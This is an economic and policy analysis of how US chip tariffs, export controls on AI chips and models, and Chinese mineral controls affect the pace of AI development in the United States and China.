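- The tariff is 25%, and it applies to servers and other products that contain chips as well as to the chips.

Multiplying these three figures gives 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.156, a 15.6% tax on building a data centre. The WTO's range would give 13.7% to 17.6%. CCIA assumes that buyers bear almost the whole tariff, and that nobody pays it twice on a chip that leaves the country and returns in a server.

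This part of the estimate is reasonable. The second part is about how investors would respond, and it is much weaker. CCIA divides the planned build-out into three groups and assigns each a share that companies would cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad:

| Who is building | Share of planned spending | Share affected (assumed) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own cash | 60% | 10% | 6 points |
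| Developers that borrow, such as Stargate and CoreWeave | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Companies' own data centres, shared sites and projects easily moved abroad | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| All | 100% | | 20% |

CCIA applied the 20% to a McKinsey projection of about $2.25 trillion over five years and got a loss of $450 billion, or $90 billion a year. In October it raised the estimate to $900 billion, or $180 billion a year. The tax was still 15.6%, and the estimate doubled because companies planned to build much more.

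CCIA explains the affected shares but doesn't derive them from a model or from past tariffs. More than half of the total comes from the assumption that borrowers would lose 40% of their projects. CCIA argues that the borrowers' investors typically expect to earn 11% to 19% a year, and that a 15.6% cost increase would use up roughly all of that return.

But a 15.6% cost increase doesn't reduce an annual return by 15.6 percentage points. If a project costs $100 million and earns the same amount each year for five years, enough for a 15% annual return, raising its cost to $115.6 million would cut the return to about 9%. Debt would make the drop larger for shareholders, because lenders get paid first. Many such projects would fail if their owners couldn't raise prices. But a company that rents out scarce chips may well be able to charge more, which CCIA's calculation leaves out.

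Financing problems can stop a project even without a new tariff. CCIA mentions a 600-megawatt Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, which its backers cancelled under financial strain in March 2026. If tariffs hit borrowers hardest, OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed than Google, because they rent much of their compute from companies that build with borrowed money.

Even if tariffs cut compute by CCIA's full 20%, the delay would be short. It would set frontier training runs back about seven weeks and the hyperscalers about three months, if growth then resumed at the old rate. If budgets stayed fixed and nothing was cancelled, buyers would get 13.5% less compute, and the delays would be one month for training runs and two months for the hyperscalers.

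CCIA also considers milder tariffs. The last two columns below apply the delay formula to the higher price alone, with fixed budgets.

| Tariff | Tax on data-centre construction | CCIA's estimate of lost GDP a year (June) | Delay to frontier training runs | Delay to hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% on chips and servers | 15.6% | $90 billion | 32 days | 57 days |
| 10% on chips and servers | 6.2% | $45 billion | 13 days | 24 days |
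| 25%, servers exempt | 4.7% | $36 billion | 10 days | 18 days |
| 10%, servers exempt | 1.9% | $16 billion | 4 days | 7 days |

Whether a tariff covers servers matters more than whether its rate is 10% or 25%. By the same arithmetic, the 100% tariff that Trump proposed in August 2025 would have amounted to a 62% tax on construction. It would have delayed frontier training runs by about three and a half months and the hyperscalers by about six.

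*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an article in the newsletter Apricitas, was more pessimistic, concluding that the boom would be "impossible" if technology companies paid the same tariffs as car manufacturers. It calculated that without the 2025 exemption, importers of computers and parts would have paid an extra $8.9 billion over a few months at the 10% baseline rate, or $19.2 billion at country-specific rates. These figures imply that the country-specific rates averaged about 22%, slightly less than the 25% in CCIA's estimate. A tariff of that size would have made the boom smaller and more expensive, but there is little reason to think it would have prevented it.

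Other estimates differ mainly in what they cover. The American Action Forum estimates the cost of a 25% semiconductor tariff at nearly $31 billion a year, or $4–8 billion after exemptions and trade deals. CCIA's figure is higher, at about $70 billion a year before any cancellations, because it includes whole servers and the much larger purchases planned for later years.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, from ITIF, another think tank, finds that a 25% tariff would cost the US economy as a whole $170 per person in the first year and a total of $4,825 per person by the tenth. A constant loss of $170 a year would total $1,700, so in this model the tariff slows growth and the annual loss increases over time. The delay formula assumes that a tariff lowers the level of AI spending but not its growth rate, so it would underestimate the damage if a lasting tariff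 also slowed that growth.

### Who pays when chips are scarce?

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $50,000 and has more orders than it can fill. A 25% tariff raises the cost to an American buyer to $62,500. If enough buyers will still pay that, Nvidia has no reason to cut its price, and the buyers bear the whole tariff. Nvidia also sells as many chips as before, so the tariff makes the build-out more expensive without reducing the amount of compute.

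Now suppose the last buyers in the queue will pay no more than $55,000. Nvidia can cut its price to $44,000 and sell every chip. The tariff is then $11,000, of which Nvidia bears $6,000 and the buyer $5,000. Nvidia could afford this, since its gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year. It could also sell the chip abroad for $50,000, but the United States takes so much of the world's AI compute that other countries couldn't easily absorb its share.

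The factories make the same number of chips in both cases, so CCIA's two main assumptions are hard to reconcile. If companies dropped a fifth of their American projects, suppliers would have unsold chips and would have to cut prices. Buyers would then no longer bear nearly the whole tariff, and the lower prices would attract other buyers, probably including the hyperscalers.

There is good evidence of a shortage. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in April 2026 that memory prices had "skyrocketed" because suppliers lacked the capacity to meet demand. The Washington Post reports that US producers of electronic components raised their prices by more than 19% in a year. This exceeds CCIA's 15.6%, though it applies to components and not to whole data centres. The largest companies raised their spending anyway.

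This protection is temporary. If a tariff cut chipmakers' earnings for several years, they might build fewer factories, which would eventually reduce the world's supply of chips. AI developers would not notice for a long time, because factories take years to build. If the shortage ended, the higher price might also mean that buyers get fewer chips.

### Would data centres move abroad?

An American company can avoid a US tariff on a server by installing it in Canada and using it over the internet. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so avoiding a 15.6% tax on it would save almost $6 billion. CCIA expects Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf states to benefit, since the hyperscalers already have sites there. US duties on flat-panel displays had a similar effect on a smaller scale after 1991, when they gave laptop makers a reason to assemble abroad.

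CCIA is estimating American GDP, so it counts a data centre that moves to Canada as a loss. But a lab can train a model in Canada too, so the loss to frontier AI would be smaller than CCIA's 20%. CCIA doesn't estimate how much of that 20% would move abroad.

Moving takes time, however, because a company that abandons an American site has to find land and electricity elsewhere and start building again. Few companies would do that once a building was under construction. CCIA expects that a tariff would rarely stop a hyperscaler's project after work had begun, and would mostly affect later phases. A company that thought the tariff was temporary might also prefer to pay it or wait.

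### The case for making chips in America

The administration argues for chip tariffs on security grounds, and its January proclamation rests on a Commerce Department investigation into how chip imports affect national security. The United States makes only 12% of the world's semiconductors, according to ITIF (2026), so it depends on factories that a foreign government could close or a war could destroy. A tariff gives chipmakers a reason to build in the United States. Officials would waive it for those that do, so the threat could work even if few companies paid the tariff.

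A 25% tariff could give companies a strong incentive to make AI chips in the United States. CCIA says production at TSMC's Arizona plant costs 50% more than in Taiwan, but manufacturing is a small part of an AI chip's price. With a 75% gross margin, a chip that sells for $50,000 costs about $12,500 to make, so making all of it in the United States at a 50% higher cost would add about $6,250. A 25% tariff on the full selling price would be $12,500, twice as much. The tariff would be smaller, and the incentive weaker, if customs officers valued the chip below its selling price, as they might when a company imports from its own supplier.

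Timing is the harder problem. ITIF says most announced American chip factories are years from opening, and CCIA says the Arizona plant produces only a fraction of what would be needed to replace imports. Until more plants open, a tariff raises costs without giving buyers an American alternative. Even then, an American-made processor might depend on memory from South Korea and on servers assembled in Mexico or Taiwan.

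How much AI companies pay in the meantime depends on who qualifies for the waiver. Lutnick has said companies that commit to US manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. If TSMC's Arizona plant exempted everything the company sells to the United States, AI companies might pay very little. If it exempted only as many chips as TSMC makes in Arizona, they would pay the tariff on most of their chips.

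The White House also defends the imports themselves. Navarro described imported capital goods, such as machinery and computers, as "the scaffolding of reindustrialization", and a White House spokesman credited the investment boom to the administration's policies. Trump's tax law lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately, which offsets part of any tariff. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told The Washington Post that he sees no chance of the United States making all of AI's inputs itself.

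CCIA proposes instead letting companies build with imported chips now. American factories could then supply the replacements when those chips wear out or become obsolete. That is plausible, but it gives chipmakers no particular reason to build those factories in the United States. It also leaves AI developers dependent on Taiwan for longer, and losing that supply would hurt them far more than a 25% tariff.

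### Steel, copper and transformers

Tariffs on metals already raise the cost of American data centres. Since 1 August 2025 the United States has charged a 50% tariff on copper pipes, wires and sheets, and on products with a lot of copper in them, such as cables and connectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 National Security Tariffs on Copper Imports*. In August 2026 the government extended its metal tariffs to more products containing steel, aluminium or copper, according to a list by the trade-law firm ST&R. Buying American metal doesn't fully avoid the added cost, because domestic producers can raise their prices when imports become more expensive. Fortune noted in March 2025 that they had done so during Trump's first term.

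These tariffs apply to the smaller part of data centre spending. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* separates computing hardware from the physical infrastructure for power, cooling and structural support. The cost of that infrastructure rises with a site's capacity in megawatts. In CCIA's breakdown, everything except computing equipment makes up 22% of spending. If tariffs raised the cost of all of that by 25%, a deliberately high assumption, the whole data centre would cost 5.5% more. That would delay frontier training runs by about 12 days and the hyperscalers by about three weeks.

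Transformers, which change the voltage of a site's incoming electricity, contain steel and copper. A late transformer is usually worse for a data centre than an expensive one, because the chips can't run without power. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the US data centres planned for 2026 face delays because infrastructure equipment is in short supply. Tariffs may worsen the shortage if they discourage foreign suppliers, but demand is growing so fast that there would probably be a shortage even without tariffs.

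The copper tariff has so far not covered refined copper, and the value of US imports of refined copper cathodes has risen 150% since 2023. But the Commerce Department has recommended a tariff on refined copper of 15% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

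## Have export controls slowed AI development in China or elsewhere?

US export controls have probably set the best Chinese models back by a few months. There is little sign that the controls have slowed American labs. The estimate for China is rough because Chinese labs also trail for reasons unrelated to chips, and China has blocked many of the chips that the US was willing to sell.

### Thresholds, memory and machines

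The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules and grants the licences. It restricts exports of finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines.

BIS scores each chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A weaker chip can also need one if it has high performance per square millimetre, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips.

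The rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. That is why TSMC can't openly make AI processors for Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's.

Since December 2024, sellers have needed a licence to export high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China by itself, although HBM packaged with a permitted processor can still be exported. The limits on chipmaking machines began in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own in 2023. ASML has never sold China an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. SMIC, China's largest foundry, therefore makes AI chips with older machines that must expose the same layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips.

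A threshold only determines which sales need a licence. BIS can then approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it, so the government can tighten or loosen the controls without changing the threshold.

### From the H800 to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power of its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. A year later BIS removed the data-exchange speed criterion, which blocked both chips.

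Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more than computing power when a company runs a finished model, so the H20 was more useful than you would expect from its score.

| Date | Change | Result for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Could buy the A800 and H800 |
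| October 2023 | Stricter chip limits | Could buy the H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and more machines | Lost direct access to HBM |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July–August 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again | Bought few, as Beijing discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Washington allows the H200 | Needed Beijing's permission too |
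| July–August 2026 | Beijing allows limited H200 imports | Received the first deliveries |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Nvidia has stopped shipping to China |

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, which it collects through the Section 232 tariff. BIS set out the other terms in January 2026. It now reviews applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores the same as the H100 and qualifies easily. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't qualify because they score about 36,000.

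The January terms also cap each chip's sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and require an American laboratory to test the chips before export. Sellers must certify that the exports won't cause a shortage for American customers.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this relaxation could shrink the performance gap between controlled and permitted chips from 23.6× to 3.54×. That reduction of about 6.7-fold matches the H200's advantage over the H20. Since the performance of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years, the best permitted chip's lag behind the leading one would fall from about six and a half years to about two and a half.

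### Beijing's own limits

Washington's approval was the easier one to get. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Yet on 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

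Beijing had been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips because those purchases take orders away from Huawei and its domestic rivals. Companies that depend on Nvidia can also lose their supply whenever American policy changes. That July, Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026).

The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, from Tom's Hardware, says that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity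 to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need 70 megawatts before cooling.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about 80,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. In its forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

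On 19 November the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. China seems to have received roughly a tenth of the approved chips.

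A Chinese lab that was short of chips in 2026 was therefore short partly because of Chinese policy. But that policy is partly a reaction to the American controls, since Beijing would have less reason to protect Huawei if it could count on a supply of Nvidia chips.

### How much compute does China have?

China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022, about 10% by Epoch AI's estimate, is roughly a seventh of the American share.

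Huawei hasn't come close to filling the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Its main model at the time, the 910C, has about 80% of an H100's computing power, so the year's output would equal about 160,000 H100s. By December, OpenAI alone was using about eleven times that much computing power. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield, the share of its chips that work, had risen to about 40% from 20% a year earlier. Output has probably grown a lot since then, but much of it depends on how many machines SMIC can get and who supplies the HBM.

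Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from a foreign manufacturer. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a processor, for companies that were secretly buying for Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries to check who their customers are.

Chinese companies also get Nvidia chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records. The central estimate is close to Huawei's annual production at the time, so smuggling could noticeably increase China's total supply of AI chips.

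Chinese companies could also legally train their models on rented Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, where customs records list the chips as belonging to someone else. The scale is uncertain, but a report in The Information links Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The House committee says Nvidia's own licence applications included possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

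Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to her. Within days BIS issued a rule against renting, which the agency says will stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes:

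- A data centre anywhere needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, which would give data centres until February 2027. Either way, any effect on Chinese models is still to come.

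The controls on the five countries added in November are also the clearest example of ones that could slow AI development outside China. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 went much further, giving 18 close allies easy access to chips and capping how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it that May before its main requirements took effect, so it can't have slowed anyone much. The new rule could delay data centres that local companies are building in South-East Asia, but its exemption protects American companies there.

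### What Chinese labs say about shortages

Chinese AI developers have said they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

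Lin's remark suggests that a shortage does the most damage to the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A company cuts these first because it can't easily turn paying customers away.

These companies have a reason to complain, because complaining may persuade Beijing to let them import more. Their applications for 3.4 million chips are better evidence. Beijing had pressed companies for years to buy Chinese chips, so they would have had little reason to apply if Huawei could meet the demand. The figure may still overstate what they would have bought, since applicants who expect to receive only part of a request have a reason to ask for more.

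### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This works fairly well for China because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first matched an open-weight model's score, on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, to when the open-weight model became available to download. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November.

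The lag grows between releases. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, simply because 29 more days had passed. An average over time is therefore longer than the lag on release day, which explains part of the difference between these estimates:

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same model a month later | 93 days |
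| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong. The questions in a private benchmark are secret, so labs can't train or tune their models on them. If the lag on such tests is twice as long, the public scores make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. The post is older than Raschka's figures, though, so the lag may have changed since.

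Tests of hacking ability also show a larger gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

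Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, or 7 points on its index. Its newer estimate, for models since January 2026, is four months, or 8 points. The trend is unclear because the change is small and the two estimates cover different periods.

By contrast, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can now complete tasks 1.74 times as long, but open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. Such estimates rely on few models, so a single strong release on either side could change that date considerably.

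### Do the controls bind?

This evidence could mean that the controls work, since China has about a seventh of America's compute, its companies complain of shortages, and its models trail America's.

The delay formula estimates the lag that a difference in compute alone would cause. With training compute growing 5.2× a year, a lab with a seventh of the compute would be about 14 months behind. If better algorithms also multiply the value of compute by three each year, the lag falls to about nine months. The calculation is crude because it assumes that Chinese labs get the same share of their country's compute as American labs do and that the gap stays constant. Nine months is close to the lag on private benchmarks, but the lag on public ones is less than half that.

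In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, also finds it surprising that closed models' advantage hasn't grown even though their developers have much more compute for training and research. He thinks closed models are more reliable in ordinary use than open models with similar scores.

The most likely explanation is that catching up takes less compute than leading. A lab that knows what works can skip the failed experiments, and it can train its model on the answers of a better one, which American companies accuse Chinese labs of doing. Replacing the formula's 3× a year with MIRI's figure of 60× a year for this kind of catching up gives a lag of about four months, the same as Epoch AI's average. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that a lab can have much less compute than the leader and still be only a few months behind.

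If this is right, Chinese labs can stay close behind the leading labs with far fewer chips, but would find it much harder to overtake them, because they would then have to run the expensive experiments themselves.

The controls may instead have pushed Chinese companies to make better use of chips and to produce their own. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes experts who say further restrictions could prompt more home-grown innovation (Zhang, 2026). Analysts cited in *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) expect more pressure on Chinese AI companies in the short term but faster development of domestic chips.

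The usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800 chips and wrote unusually detailed software to make up for the slow connections between them. On a composite of four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, V3 scored 94.1, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

But V3 is weak evidence that controls don't matter. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, a powerful Nvidia chip that the early rules let China buy until October 2023. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's chips, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia. Labs with plenty of chips also try to save compute, because an efficient method lets them train a better model on the same hardware.

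Domestic chipmakers have gained more clearly. The H200 arrived "too late for Nvidia", according to the headline of James's article, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. Over a decade, this could leave China with a chip industry that export controls can't affect. But Chinese AI hasn't necessarily developed faster so far, since companies had to use worse chips in the meantime.

The two readings can both be true, because using chips more efficiently reduces the damage from a shortage without removing it. Unless Chinese labs would have taken the lead without the controls, the controls can't have set them back by more than the whole measured lag, about three to ten months. Some of that lag surely has other causes. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, even though export controls don't limit Amazon's access to chips. Labs with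 less money, fewer users or less experience also fall behind.

Under the same formula, doubling a Chinese lab's compute would bring its models forward by three to five months, which is about how far Chinese models lag on public benchmarks. So even a moderate compute shortage could account for most of that lag.

### What would settle the question

The next year should test whether limited compute holds Chinese companies back, because they have lost licensed Nvidia chips and may lose rented ones at about the same time. If it does, models they start training in 2027 should come out further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. If the lag stays near 60 to 100 days while the compute gap widens, efficiency and imitation matter more than compute. Smuggling could undermine this test by replacing the lost chips.

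Three other kinds of evidence would help. Private benchmarks would show whether Chinese models are as close behind American ones as public tests suggest. Disclosures of training compute would show whether Chinese labs reach a given capability with less compute than American labs needed at the same date. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei chips, without a long delay, would be good evidence that the export limits on Nvidia's chips no longer matter much.

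### Have lost sales hurt American chip research?

Nvidia's accounts do not yet support its long-standing argument that losing China would weaken American chipmakers by reducing the sales that pay for research. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and only 2% of that ($2.4 billion) came from China. Operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% to $9.2 billion. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, so lack of money was not limiting its research.

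Losing sales to China hurt Nvidia little because chips were scarce. When Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers make, it can sell the ones China would have bought to other customers. The controls may therefore have slightly helped American labs by leaving them more chips and memory.

Smaller or less fortunate suppliers have suffered more than Nvidia. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that export controls had cut the market value of the affected American suppliers by $130 billion and reduced their profitability and employment. Makers of chipmaking machines are probably more exposed than Nvidia, because China has been one of their largest markets.

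Losing sales in China might also hurt Nvidia later. If Chinese developers write all their software for Huawei's chips, Huawei could compete for customers in other countries, and Nvidia would have no large alternative market if American demand slumped.

### Controls on the models themselves

Export controls on AI first targeted chips, but the US government has also tried to restrict models. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government dropped this requirement with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

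The government went further on 12 June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as customers abroad. Reports suggest that someone had bypassed the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

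Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

Lawyers described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Earlier controls had applied to chip shipments or transfers of model weights, and US rules had generally not treated remote use of American software as an export.

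The episode interrupted access much more clearly than it slowed development. Switching off a service doesn't stop its chips from being used to train the next model, and might even free some for research. If the letter slowed Anthropic's work, it was most likely through its foreign staff, who had to wait two weeks for their exemption. Anthropic's release dates show no obvious gap. According to Raschka, Fable 5 came out around 9 June and the better Fable 5.1 around 1 September, 12 weeks later. Anthropic might have released Fable 5.1 sooner without the interruption, but it was so short that any delay was probably three weeks at most.

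A longer ban on selling its best model abroad could seriously hurt a lab by cutting revenue that pays for compute. The government now has more ways to delay a model's release or sale. An executive order in June 2026 set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

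Bans also give customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where America's ability to deny others its GPS signal led Europe to build its own system at great expense. A government that wants a substitute for American AI today can download a Chinese open-weight model, which the American government can't switch off.

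## Could a supply cut-off do what tariffs have not?

A supply cut-off could slow frontier AI far more than a tariff, but probably only if it stopped chip production in Taiwan. Each year without new AI chips would delay frontier AI by roughly seven months to a year. Smaller cut-offs since 2023 have caused no visible delay, because chipmakers used their stockpiles, found other suppliers or outbid other buyers.

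### Why a missing part is worse than an expensive one

Suppose a factory builds 1,000 servers a month and sells them for $500,000 each. Every server needs eight AI chips, plus 200 simple transistors at ten cents each. If the price of transistors rises tenfold, a server costs $180 more to make, which is less than 0.04% of its price.

Now suppose that the price stays the same but transistor deliveries fall by 60%. The factory has enough for only 400 servers. It loses $300 million of sales a month because it lacks $12,000 worth of parts. Economists write this as a minimum:

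servers built = min(AI chips / 8, transistors / 200)

Here that is the smaller of 1,000 and 400. Buying more AI chips wouldn't help, because the scarcest input sets the limit.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the factory has no stocks and can't use another part. A three-month stock of transistors would fill the gap for five months, because deliveries would still cover 40% of the factory's needs. In that time its engineers might approve another company's transistor.

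The factory could also outbid other buyers. Paying $10 per transistor would add only about $2,000 to the cost of a server, while a toymaker would stop buying at a much lower price. Outbidding them works only if other industries use a large share of the supply, so a shortage is most dangerous to AI when AI companies already use most of the scarce input.

### China's controls on minerals

China refines about 99% of the world's new gallium, according to the US Geological Survey, and is the largest producer of germanium. AI processors are mostly silicon, but data centres use gallium compounds in the lasers that send data between servers, and optical fibres contain germanium.

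China began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of both metals, as well as antimony and some very hard materials. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

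The ban on sales to the United States lasted almost a year, during which AI companies greatly increased their spending. American buyers had stockpiles, and some Chinese material probably still reached them through other countries. In 2024 the Geological Survey had used a model to estimate that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the US economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of GDP. Nothing that happened in 2025 suggests that this estimate was far too low.

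China's controls on rare earths have had more effect. These 17 metals are used in, among other things, the strong magnets in hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven of them. Within weeks some carmakers ran out of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. AI companies reported no comparable stoppage.

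In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths and extended to goods made abroad, including some in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing said it would decide case by case on exports for making the most advanced chips. The controls were similar in design to the American rule on foreign chips made with US technology. In principle, they gave China some control over what ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers could produce.

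China suspended most of these rules after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month, so it never tested them. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension by two months on 9 November 2026, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) gives the new end date as 10 January 2027. The licence requirements from April 2025 still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

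There is no direct evidence of how the October rules would affect AI. A chip factory uses small amounts of rare earths and could outbid most other users if the metals were scarce. Outbidding them would help less if Beijing refused licences to particular chipmakers, which would then depend on stocks, smuggling and the few refineries outside China.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared Wingtech would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court also restricted Wingtech's control. In early October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories.

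Either side could stop production. Nexperia made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, in Europe. A plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut up the wafers and packaged the chips for about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. China held back the finished chips, and the Dutch side then stopped sending wafers.

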